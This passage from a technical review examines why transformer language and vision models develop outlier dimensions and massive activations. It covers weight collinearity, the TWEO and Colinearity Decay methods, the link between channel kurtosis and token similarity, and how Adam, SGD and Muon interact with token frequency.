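Liang and colleagues traced the extreme values to the feed-forward blocks. Such a block multiplies its input x by a matrix A, applies an activation function such as GELU, and multiplies the result by a second matrix B. Leaving out the activation function, the output at coordinate k is $w^\top A x$, where w is row k of B. A singular value decomposition splits A into separate channels, each with an input direction $v_i$, an output direction $u_i$ and a strength $s_i$. This gives

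$$y_k = \sum_i s_i\,(w^\top u_i)\,(v_i^\top x)$$

Each term is a product of three numbers: how strong the channel is, how far w points along the channel's output, and how far the input points along the channel's input. If all three are large for the same channel, the output is extreme. Liang and colleagues call the match between w and $u_i$ collinearity.

They checked the formula on a vision transformer, in the first layer with an extreme value. The strongest channel alone gave

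$$18.189 \times (-9.1847) \times (-5.6165) \approx 938$$

With GELU included, the estimate was 884 and the observed value was 880, so one channel accounts for almost the whole outlier. In the gated feed-forward blocks of Llama and Qwen models, alignment between the two matrices that process the input can increase the values further.

The calculation shows where the value comes from in the finished model, but not why training produced those weights, because the formula without GELU holds for any matrices. The value also depends on the input, since the strongest channel would contribute nothing if x had no component along $v_1$. Because $u_1$ has length 1, a product of −9.18 shows that w is long as well as fairly well aligned, so weight size is also part of the explanation.

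Liang and colleagues then added a penalty to the training loss that grows with the fourth power of each block output. With a target size of 3, an output of 1.5 counts as 0.06 in the average that the penalty measures, and an output of 30 counts as 10,000. They tested it on ViT and on Swin, a vision transformer in which patches attend only to others in the same small window.

| Model | Largest value during training | Largest value after training | Accuracy (%) | Largest value during training, with penalty | Accuracy with penalty (%) |
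|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-T | 1,556 | 534 | 81.2 | 22 | 81.4 |
| Swin-S | 6,402 | 1,758 | 82.7 | 22 | 82.8 |
| Swin-B | 4,824 | 876 | 83.5 | 23 | 83.4 |
| ViT-S | 328 | 174 | 79.8 | 36 | 79.6 |
| ViT-B | 1,579 | 106 | 81.3 | 38 | 81.3 |

Swin has no causal mask and no [CLS] token, yet it produced some of the largest values, so neither is necessary for outliers. The values fell before training ended, as kurtosis did in the vision transformer that He and colleagues trained. Measuring only finished image models can therefore understate how large their outliers were earlier in training.

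The penalty also worked for language models. In GPT-2 XL, with about 1.5 billion parameters, it cut the largest value during training from 32,889 to 19, and perplexity improved from 13.8 to 12.4. It also allowed training in an 8-bit number format in which the ordinary models collapsed. So a model can predict well on the same data without extreme values. But the penalty would suppress large values whether the text or the optimizer caused them, so its success doesn't show which one did.

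### Weakening the alignment

In a follow-up that tested the collinearity mechanism more directly, Tong, Liang and colleagues (2026, *Colinearity Decay*) removed the channels of A that aligned most closely with rows of B from a trained vision transformer, without retraining it. Removing one or two channels sharply reduced the largest activation and left accuracy close to the original. This supports collinearity as the immediate cause of the outliers in that model. It also suggests that much of the alignment was unnecessary for the model's accuracy.

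They then built a training rule that weakens such alignment. For two successive matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$, it shrinks $W_2$ slightly at each step:

$$W_2 \leftarrow W_2 - \eta\,\lambda\, W_2 W_1 W_1^\top$$

Here λ sets the rule's strength. The parts of $W_2$ that line up with the strongest outputs of $W_1$ shrink the most, which is not true of ordinary weight decay. Tong and colleagues compared the rule with the TWEO penalty.

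| Model | Method | Largest block output | Accuracy (%) | Accuracy at 4 bits (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | Ordinary training | 250.6 | 81.4 | 76.5 |
| ViT-B | TWEO | 18.6 | 81.2 | 73.9 |
| ViT-B | Colinearity Decay | 162.4 | 81.6 | 77.8 |
| Swin-T | Ordinary training | 498.3 | 81.1 | 71.3 |
| Swin-T | TWEO | 47.5 | 81.2 | 76.3 |
| Swin-T | Colinearity Decay | 139.9 | 81.3 | 76.5 |

TWEO made the outliers much smaller, but the 4-bit models did better with Colinearity Decay. In ViT-B, 4-bit accuracy was even lower with TWEO than with ordinary training, so the size of the largest activation is a poor guide to how well a model can be quantized.

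The rule can also be applied to a normalization layer's gains and the matrix that follows them. Applying it only to those pairs lowered ViT-B's largest output from 250.6 to 236.3, while applying it only to pairs of matrices inside the attention and feed-forward blocks lowered the output to 167.1. Most of the reduction in this model therefore came from weights other than the gains.

Much of the large output remained in ViT-B, either because the rule was mild or because alignment isn't the only source. Tong and colleagues list attention, the residual stream, normalization and data-dependent routing as other possible sources. Their position is more cautious than the one in *TWEO*, which two of them co-wrote.

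### The current input and the training data

An outlier can be "data-independent" in two senses. It may be independent of the current input, appearing whatever the trained model is given, or independent of the training data, so that it would have appeared whatever the model had learned from. The noise test is evidence for independence from the input but provides almost no evidence about independence from the training data.

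The Qwen model was trained on text. If skewed token frequencies had caused training to align w with $u_1$, the trained weights would amplify noise just as they amplify text, and the test would give the same result. Comparing the trained model with the untrained one can't separate the effect of the data from that of the optimizer either, because training introduces both at the same time.

In other models too, the outlier dimensions do not depend on the current input. LLaVA-1.5-7B is a version of Llama 2 7B trained further to take images as well as text. *See What You Are Told* (2025) found massive activations at some of its image tokens in coordinates 1415 and 2533, the same two as in Llama 2 7B. *Mitigating Attention Sinks and Massive Activations in Audio-Visual Speech Recognition with LLMs* (2025) gives an example in which a language model received sound and video. The first token and two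 later ones became attention sinks, and all three had massive activations in the same coordinates. Both models learned from text first and seem to have reused the coordinates they already used for text.

Some training experiments suggest that attention sinks depend on the training data. Gu and colleagues moved the sink, and in other runs almost eliminated it, by changing only the training text. To show that massive activations are independent of the training data, researchers would need to run similar experiments, training models on different data and testing them on the same noise.

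The models of images, proteins and speech are more informative than the noise test because their training data was different. They rule out word frequency as a necessary cause of outliers. Some other imbalance in the data could still be necessary, since photographs repeat patches of background, speech contains pauses, and some amino acids are several times as common as others.

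## How token frequency and Adam can act together

Models trained on images or proteins have outliers even though their data contains no words, while small models trained on ordinary text with SGD have almost none. Both results fit the combined account, in which text or architecture creates a large shared component and Adam aligns it with a coordinate axis. Token frequency can also directly change the size of Adam's steps, in which case the effects of text and optimizer are not additive.

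### Similar tokens and channel kurtosis

The identity from He and colleagues that links channel kurtosis to token similarity holds for any set of vectors, and its derivation takes only a few steps. Write the residual stream of n tokens as a table with a row for each token and a column for each coordinate, so that $x_{\alpha i}$ is the value of token α at coordinate i. Take two coordinates, multiply their values at each token and add up the products. Then square that sum, and add up the squares over all pairs of coordinates:

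$$\sum_{i,j}\Big(\sum_\alpha x_{\alpha i}\,x_{\alpha j}\Big)^2=\sum_{i,j}\sum_{\alpha,\beta}x_{\alpha i}\,x_{\alpha j}\,x_{\beta i}\,x_{\beta j}$$

The right side runs over two coordinates and two tokens, and the order of addition doesn't matter. Adding over the coordinates first gives

$$\sum_{\alpha,\beta}\Big(\sum_i x_{\alpha i}\,x_{\beta i}\Big)^2=\sum_{\alpha,\beta}(x_\alpha\cdot x_\beta)^2$$

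This total depends only on how long the tokens' vectors are and how closely they line up.

Channel kurtosis comes from the pairs with i = j. For these, the inner sum is $n s_j^2$, where $s_j$ is the typical size of coordinate j. Scale the table so that the average of $s_j^2$ is 1. The squares of these sums then add up to $n^2 d\,\kappa_{\text{channel}}$. Call the contribution of all other pairs C, after dividing everything by $n^2 d$:

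$$\kappa_{\text{channel}} + C = d\times\text{average of}\left(\frac{x_\alpha\cdot x_\beta}{d}\right)^2$$

If all vectors have the same length, the term in brackets is the cosine similarity between two tokens, so channel kurtosis can't exceed d times the average squared similarity. For unrelated vectors, this limit is about 1, the lowest value channel kurtosis can take.

The identity uses squared similarity, so kurtosis can also be high when a coordinate is strongly positive for half the tokens and strongly negative for the rest, even though the average similarity is then about zero. If the vectors' lengths differ a lot, a single long vector can dominate the total, as the first token's would in Llama 2 7B.

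### An example with 768 coordinates

Suppose the residual stream has 768 coordinates, as in BERT-base, and the average similarity between tokens is 0.8. Each vector has a squared length of 768. A shared component accounts for 80% of that, or 614.4. Noise that differs from token to token accounts for the rest, adding 0.2 to each coordinate's average square.

If the shared component lies on one axis, that coordinate has an average square of 614.6 and every other coordinate has 0.2:

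$$\kappa_{\text{channel}}=\frac{614.6^2+767\times0.2^2}{768}\approx 492$$

If it points in a random direction, coordinate j has an average square of $0.8z_j^2+0.2$, where $z_j$ behaves like a draw from a normal distribution. On average $z_j^2$ is 1 and $z_j^4$ is 3, so

$$\kappa_{\text{channel}}\approx 0.8^2\times 3+2\times0.8\times0.2+0.2^2\approx 2.3$$

| Where the shared component lies | Channel kurtosis | Correlations between coordinates (C) | Total |
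|---|---|---|---|
| On one axis | 491.9 | 0 | 491.9 |
| Equally on ten axes | 49.5 | 442.4 | 491.9 |
| In a random direction | 2.3 | 489.6 | 491.9 |

The tokens are equally similar in all three cases, so the total is the same. The second row also shows that lower kurtosis can mean more outlier dimensions, since ten equal outlier dimensions give a tenth of the kurtosis of a single one.

Channel kurtosis depends as much on the size of the shared component as on its direction. If the average similarity between tokens is 0.2 instead of 0.8, a component that lies entirely on one axis gives a channel kurtosis of only about 32. Anything that makes tokens more alike therefore raises the kurtosis that an optimizer can produce by aligning the component with an axis.

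### What makes tokens similar

Token frequency is one possible cause of outlier dimensions. In five of the eight models that Macocco and colleagues studied, the outlier dimensions push the model towards predicting common words in nearly every context, so these dimensions must have similar values from token to token.

Architecture and depth contribute to outlier dimensions before training begins. In a deep transformer with random starting weights, token vectors become more similar from layer to layer. The extreme case, in which they all point the same way, is called rank collapse. He and colleagues found that trained Pythia models are very close to rank collapse. In their own 1.2-billion-parameter model, scaling down what each block adds to the residual stream made token vectors less similar and reduced the outliers, mainly in the early layers.

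They think the prediction task also plays a part, because predicting well requires making some inputs more alike and others less alike. This might explain why the most extreme kurtosis rarely occurs in the last layers, since it would be hard to get different predictions from nearly identical vectors.

He and colleagues say that their argument linking similarity to outliers is not fully rigorous. Greater similarity raises the total, but the whole increase could be in C, leaving kurtosis low. They prove a version of the link for normally distributed features and otherwise rely on measurements. In models trained with Adam, kurtosis and similarity peaked at about the same training steps.

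The identity also doesn't establish whether the large coordinate or the similarity between tokens came first. If each token has 768 unrelated coordinates of typical size 1, raising one of them to about 55 for every token increases the average similarity from 0 to 0.8. So if Adam made a single coordinate grow for a reason unrelated to token similarity, the tokens would still become similar, and the measurements would look the same.

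### Rare words and Adam's advantage

Word frequency affects how well Adam and gradient descent learn. In *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024) trained a small GPT-2 on Wikipedia text and grouped the words it had to predict by frequency, with each of the ten groups making up about a tenth of the text. Stochastic gradient descent made little or no progress on the rarest groups, while Adam improved on all ten.

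They explain the difference with a toy problem. Each word k has one weight, which should go to zero, and the word's share of the text, $\pi_k$, multiplies its part of the loss. After t steps of gradient descent with learning rate η, the remaining fraction of the distance is

$$(1-\eta\,\pi_k)^t$$

After 100 steps of gradient descent with η = 1, the weight for a word that makes up 10% of the text has 0.003% of the distance left to move, while the weight for a word that makes up 0.01% has 99% left. A learning rate high enough for the rare word would make the common word's weight overshoot. Sign descent, a simplified form of Adam, uses only the sign of each gradient, so the frequency factor $\pi_k$ drops out and both weights move at the same speed.

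Kunstner and colleagues trained image classifiers on balanced and skewed data with both kinds of optimizer to test whether skewed frequencies cause the gap. They made one skewed dataset by adding about 10,000 rare classes to MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The rare classes contain copies of MNIST images with a barcode drawn in the corner.

| Data | Images per class | Gradient descent | Adam |
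|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | About 5,000 in each of 10 classes | Loss falls to 0 | Loss falls to 0 |
| MNIST with added classes | As above, plus 5 in each of about 10,000 classes | Almost no progress on the rare classes | Progress on both groups |
| Part of ImageNet | Equal | About as fast as Adam | About as fast as SGD |
| Part of ImageNet | Proportional to 1/k for the k-th class | Slower, especially on rare classes | Faster |

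Vision transformers showed the same pattern on ImageNet. Even when class frequencies are skewed, gradient descent can learn every class quickly if the inputs have almost nothing in common. Giving rare classes more weight in the loss also helps SGD.

Kunstner and colleagues varied the data and the optimizer independently, as a study of outlier dimensions should, but they measured only the loss. Their results do affect how to read the outlier experiments with SGD, because two models with the same average loss may have learned different words, with the SGD model weaker on rare ones. This difference doesn't support the frequency explanation, however. An SGD model should have learned the common words at least as well as the rare ones, so it should have had outlier dimensions if favouring common words were enough to create them.

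### How Adam shifts the vocabulary table

Frequency and Adam can also produce a shared component together, at least in the vocabulary table. When a model predicts the next token, the gradient for token i's row in the unembedding matrix is

$$g_i=(p_i-y_i)\,h$$

Here h is the final vector, $p_i$ is the predicted probability of token i, and $y_i$ is 1 for the token that follows and 0 for all others. The probabilities sum to 1, so the gradients of all rows sum to zero. *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* shows that SGD therefore leaves the average row unchanged, if the calculation includes only these output gradients.

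Adam divides each step by the square root of a running average of squared gradients, and that average is roughly proportional to a token's frequency. If one token is 1,600 times as common as another, Adam enlarges the rarer token's steps by a factor of about 40 relative to the common token's.

Suppose the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.5, another common token 0.49 and a rare token 0.01. With SGD, their rows move by 0.5, −0.49 and −0.01 times h, which adds up to zero. If Adam makes the rare token's step 40 times as large, the movements add up to −0.39 times h, and the average row moves away from h. This example leaves out Adam's averaging over time.

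Kar (2026), in *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens*, derives the exact change for each coordinate j of the average row:

$$\Delta\bar w_j=-\eta\;\mathrm{Cov}_i\,(D_{ij},\,M_{ij})$$

M is the running average of the gradients, D is the factor by which the optimizer scales M, and the covariance is taken over the vocabulary. The average row does not change if the scaling is unrelated to the gradients. Kar proves that SGD, Shampoo and Muon all leave the average unchanged, apart from the effect of any weight decay. In a test with 512 classes, the average moved by 0.66 with Adam and only by rounding errors with the other three optimizers.

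Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk propose Coupled Adam, an optimizer that replaces each token's average squared gradient with the average over the whole vocabulary. They tested it on models with 125 million parameters, each trained on 20 billion tokens with three random seeds. Only the optimizer for the vocabulary table differed, and all other weights used Adam.

| Optimizer for the vocabulary table | Length of the average vector, relative to a typical vector | Loss |
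|---|---|---|
| Adam | 0.82 | 3.03 |
| SGD with momentum | 0.02 | 3.00 |
| Coupled Adam | 0.03 | 2.97 |

With Adam, the vocabulary vectors share a very large component. If the vectors were equally long, a ratio of 0.82 would mean an average similarity of about 0.67. With 768 coordinates per vector, channel kurtosis would then be about 350 if the shared component lay along one axis and about 2 if it pointed in a random direction.

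Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk don't test which of these is true. They report the length of the average vector, how evenly the vectors spread in all directions, the ratio of the vocabulary table's smallest to its largest singular value, and how well similarities between vectors match human ratings of word pairs. Rotating the vectors would leave all four measures unchanged, so they can't reveal outlier dimensions.

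### When the shift reaches the residual stream

Some models use one embedding table for both input and output tokens. In those models, a shift in the table adds the same component to every token's starting vector, so that component enters the residual stream directly.

In a model with separate input and output embedding tables, a shift shared by all output rows can barely affect the rest of the network. Kar points out that adding the same vector to every output row changes all logits by the same amount, which leaves the softmax output unchanged. The gradients for the rest of the network also stay the same, so the shift can matter only through side effects such as rounding, weight decay or extra terms in the loss.

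This makes the shift a poor explanation for the outlier dimensions in newer language models. Five of the six models with separate tables that Macocco and colleagues studied use their outlier dimensions to favour common words, while the two with a shared table have the fewest outlier dimensions. If the shift were the main cause, we would expect the opposite.

Adam's scaling doesn't fully explain the shift either. With Coupled Adam, the average vector's relative length still rose to 0.14 in a 2.6-billion-parameter model trained on 210 billion tokens, compared with 0.41 for ordinary Adam. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk suspect that the shared table is responsible, because it also receives gradients from its use as an input table, and those need not sum to zero.

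### Step sizes for tokens and for coordinates

When Adam updates a vocabulary table, it adjusts the step size across tokens, which helps with rare words, and across coordinates, which can favour the coordinate axes over other directions. Some other optimizers make only one of these adjustments.

| Rule for the vocabulary table | Separate step sizes for tokens | Separate step sizes for coordinates |
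|---|---|---|
| SGD | No | No |
| Adam | Yes | Yes |
| Coupled Adam | No | Yes |
| Adam with one average per token | Yes | No |

The last rule averages the squared gradients over all of a token's coordinates. That average depends only on the length of the token's gradient, which a rotation doesn't change, so the rule treats all directions in the residual stream alike. Coupled Adam still scales each coordinate separately, so there is no reason to expect it to prevent outlier dimensions.

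*When Can You Get Away with Low Memory Adam?* (2025) compares the two kinds of sharing in a linear model while gradually removing rare tokens from the vocabulary. Sharing the average across a token's coordinates worked with both large and small vocabularies, but sharing it across tokens worked only with a small vocabulary and made the loss worse with a large one. Adam's advantage on rare words therefore seems to depend on giving each token its own step size, which an optimizer can do without favouring any axis.

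The results for Coupled Adam seem to contradict this, because it shares the average across tokens and still reached a lower loss than Adam in the small models. In a 1.3-billion-parameter model, though, its loss was slightly higher than Adam's after 26 billion tokens (2.448 against 2.433) and about equal after 105 billion. Separate step sizes for tokens may mainly speed up early training.

None of these studies reports kurtosis. The vocabulary table is also only one of many matrices that write to the residual stream, so changing its optimizer alone may not remove outliers.

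### Why Adam can underestimate rare tokens

Although Adam learns rare tokens faster than SGD, it can end up giving them too little probability. A rare token is absent from most batches, and in those batches a small gradient lowers its logit. When the token does occur, a large gradient raises the logit but also increases the running average that Adam divides by. This makes the upward step smaller than it should be, and the downward steps grow again as the average decays.

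Kar solves a simplified case exactly, with RMSProp instead of Adam and a token that appears at regular intervals. Let r be the number of batches between appearances times $1-\beta_2$. When the intervals are long, the ratio of the predicted probability to the true frequency settles near

$$\frac{r}{2\,(e^{r/2}-1)}$$

The learning rate doesn't affect this result. In FineWeb-Edu, the average token in the rarest third of the text occurs about seven times per million tokens. With batches of 4,096 tokens, it appears in about one batch in 36. If $\beta_2$ is 0.95, r is 1.8 and the model gives the token about 62% of the probability it should. If $\beta_2$ is 0.999, the model gives it 99% of that probability. In Kar's simulations, momentum made little difference to the bias, but the bias was much larger when rare tokens appeared at random intervals.

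The bias favours common tokens, as do the outlier dimensions in several models. The two could be related, but Kar's theory covers only output biases, one for each token, and includes no hidden coordinates. The effect should also nearly vanish in large training runs, where a batch of half a million tokens would contain the average rare token several times.

### An attention sink trained with Adam and with SGD

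*Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (Guo, Pai et al., 2024) compares Adam and SGD on artificial text designed to produce attention sinks. Each sequence begins with a start token, and most of the characters after it follow each other about as often as they do in Shakespeare. The exceptions come after "t", "e" and the space, which are triggers. The next character after a trigger is a copy of the character before the trigger, so "he" is followed by another "h".

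A feed-forward block can learn which character usually follows another, so the model needs its attention head only after trigger characters. Everywhere else, information from earlier characters makes the prediction worse, so the head uses the start token as a sink, and training shrinks what that token contributes to the output. As this contribution shrinks, attending to the start token becomes more useful, so the stronger attention and the smaller contribution reinforce each other.

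Models with one or two layers had attention sinks but no unusually large vectors in the residual stream. With three layers, the start token's vector could also become much longer than the others, depending on the optimizer and on whether attention used softmax or ReLU, which doesn't force the attention weights to sum to 1.

| Optimizer | Attention | Attention sink | Very long start-token vector |
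|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | Softmax | Yes | Yes, and its length grows steadily |
| SGD | Softmax | Yes | No |
| Adam | ReLU | No (tested with one layer) | No |

Guo and colleagues offer a possible explanation for the steady growth. They split the start token's vector into m times a direction that attracts attention, plus a remainder of length 1. Normalization comes before attention, so the attention score depends on

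$$\frac{m+\rho}{\sqrt{m^2+2\rho m+1}}$$

where ρ measures how far the remainder points in the same direction. As m grows, this fraction approaches 1 and the gradient for m falls in proportion to $1/m^3$, so doubling m makes it eight times smaller.

SGD's steps shrink with the gradient, while Adam's stay nearly the same length. Guo and colleagues simulated both optimizers on a single number m with a learning rate of 0.3. According to their formula, m would grow from 1 to about 6.5 in 10,000 steps with SGD, and to about 3,000 with constant steps of 0.3. In their simulation, m grew linearly with Adam after a warm-up but stayed small with SGD.

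The growth also appears in a real language model, OLMo-7B. Across its saved checkpoints, the first token's vector lengthened roughly linearly over about 449,000 training steps, while the lengths of other tokens' vectors settled at small values.

These experiments concern massive activations at a sink token. Guo and colleagues measured the length of the vector, not the size of its coordinates. Rotating a vector doesn't change its length, so Adam must do more here than turn an existing component towards an axis. The same arithmetic could lengthen a component that all tokens share.

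Guo and colleagues chose the three most frequent characters as triggers, yet the sink formed on the start token, which occurs once per sequence. When they left out the start token, triggers and delimiters seemed to become sinks and the first character did not. Frequency may explain why the triggers became sinks, but so may their special role in the task. The experiment can't separate the two because it didn't vary how common the characters were.

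### Whether the optimizer changes the size of the shared component

The experiment with SGD on artificial text and a comparison of Adam and Muon both suggest that Adam affects the size of the shared component as well as its direction, so text and architecture alone don't determine its size. For the comparison, Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 and a small vision transformer with each optimizer, tuning the learning rate separately for each. They then measured the effective rank of the hidden states, which is 1 if all vectors lie along one line and rises as they spread over more directions.

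| Optimizer | Effective rank, GPT-2 | Effective rank, vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 11.1 | 1.9 |
| SGD | (not trained) | 3.4 |
| Muon | 16.0 | 6.9 |

(The values are averages over 12 layers.)

Effective rank doesn't depend on the choice of axes. It was low in the vision transformer trained with Adam, where almost all of the vectors' squared length lay along very few directions. The other optimizers spread it more widely. If one of those few directions is the shared component, Adam made that component relatively larger and may also have aligned it with an axis.

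The result from He and colleagues suggests the opposite, since their rotated optimizers made tokens more similar than Adam did. Both results may be right, because average similarity and effective rank are different measures and the two studies used different optimizers. The only conclusion both results support is that the choice of optimizer affects more than the axes.

*Same Architecture, Different Capacity* measures how the number of directions that feed-forward blocks use effectively grows as the blocks get wider. It compares GPT-2 models trained with AdamW and Muon, separating tokens by frequency. For rare tokens, doubling the width multiplied this number by about 1.4 with AdamW and 2.0 with Muon. For mid-frequency tokens, the factors were about 1.2 and 1.9. For the most common tokens, the gap between the optimizers was smaller and the fit was less reliable.

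The effect of the optimizer therefore depends on token frequency, but these figures come from inside the feed-forward blocks, not from the residual stream. The calculation subtracts the average vector, which removes any component that all tokens share. Every model was trained on the same text, so the comparison shows how AdamW treats rare tokens in text with skewed token frequencies, but not what it would do without the skew.

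No published experiment seems to have varied both the skew of token frequencies and the optimizer and then measured outlier dimensions. Training models with Adam and with Muon, each on text with skewed and with flatter token frequencies, would test whether the two causes interact. If skewed frequencies create a shared component whatever the optimizer, flatter frequencies should shorten the average vector under both. If skewed frequencies act mainly through Adam's step sizes, flatter frequencies should shorten it much more under Adam than under Muon.
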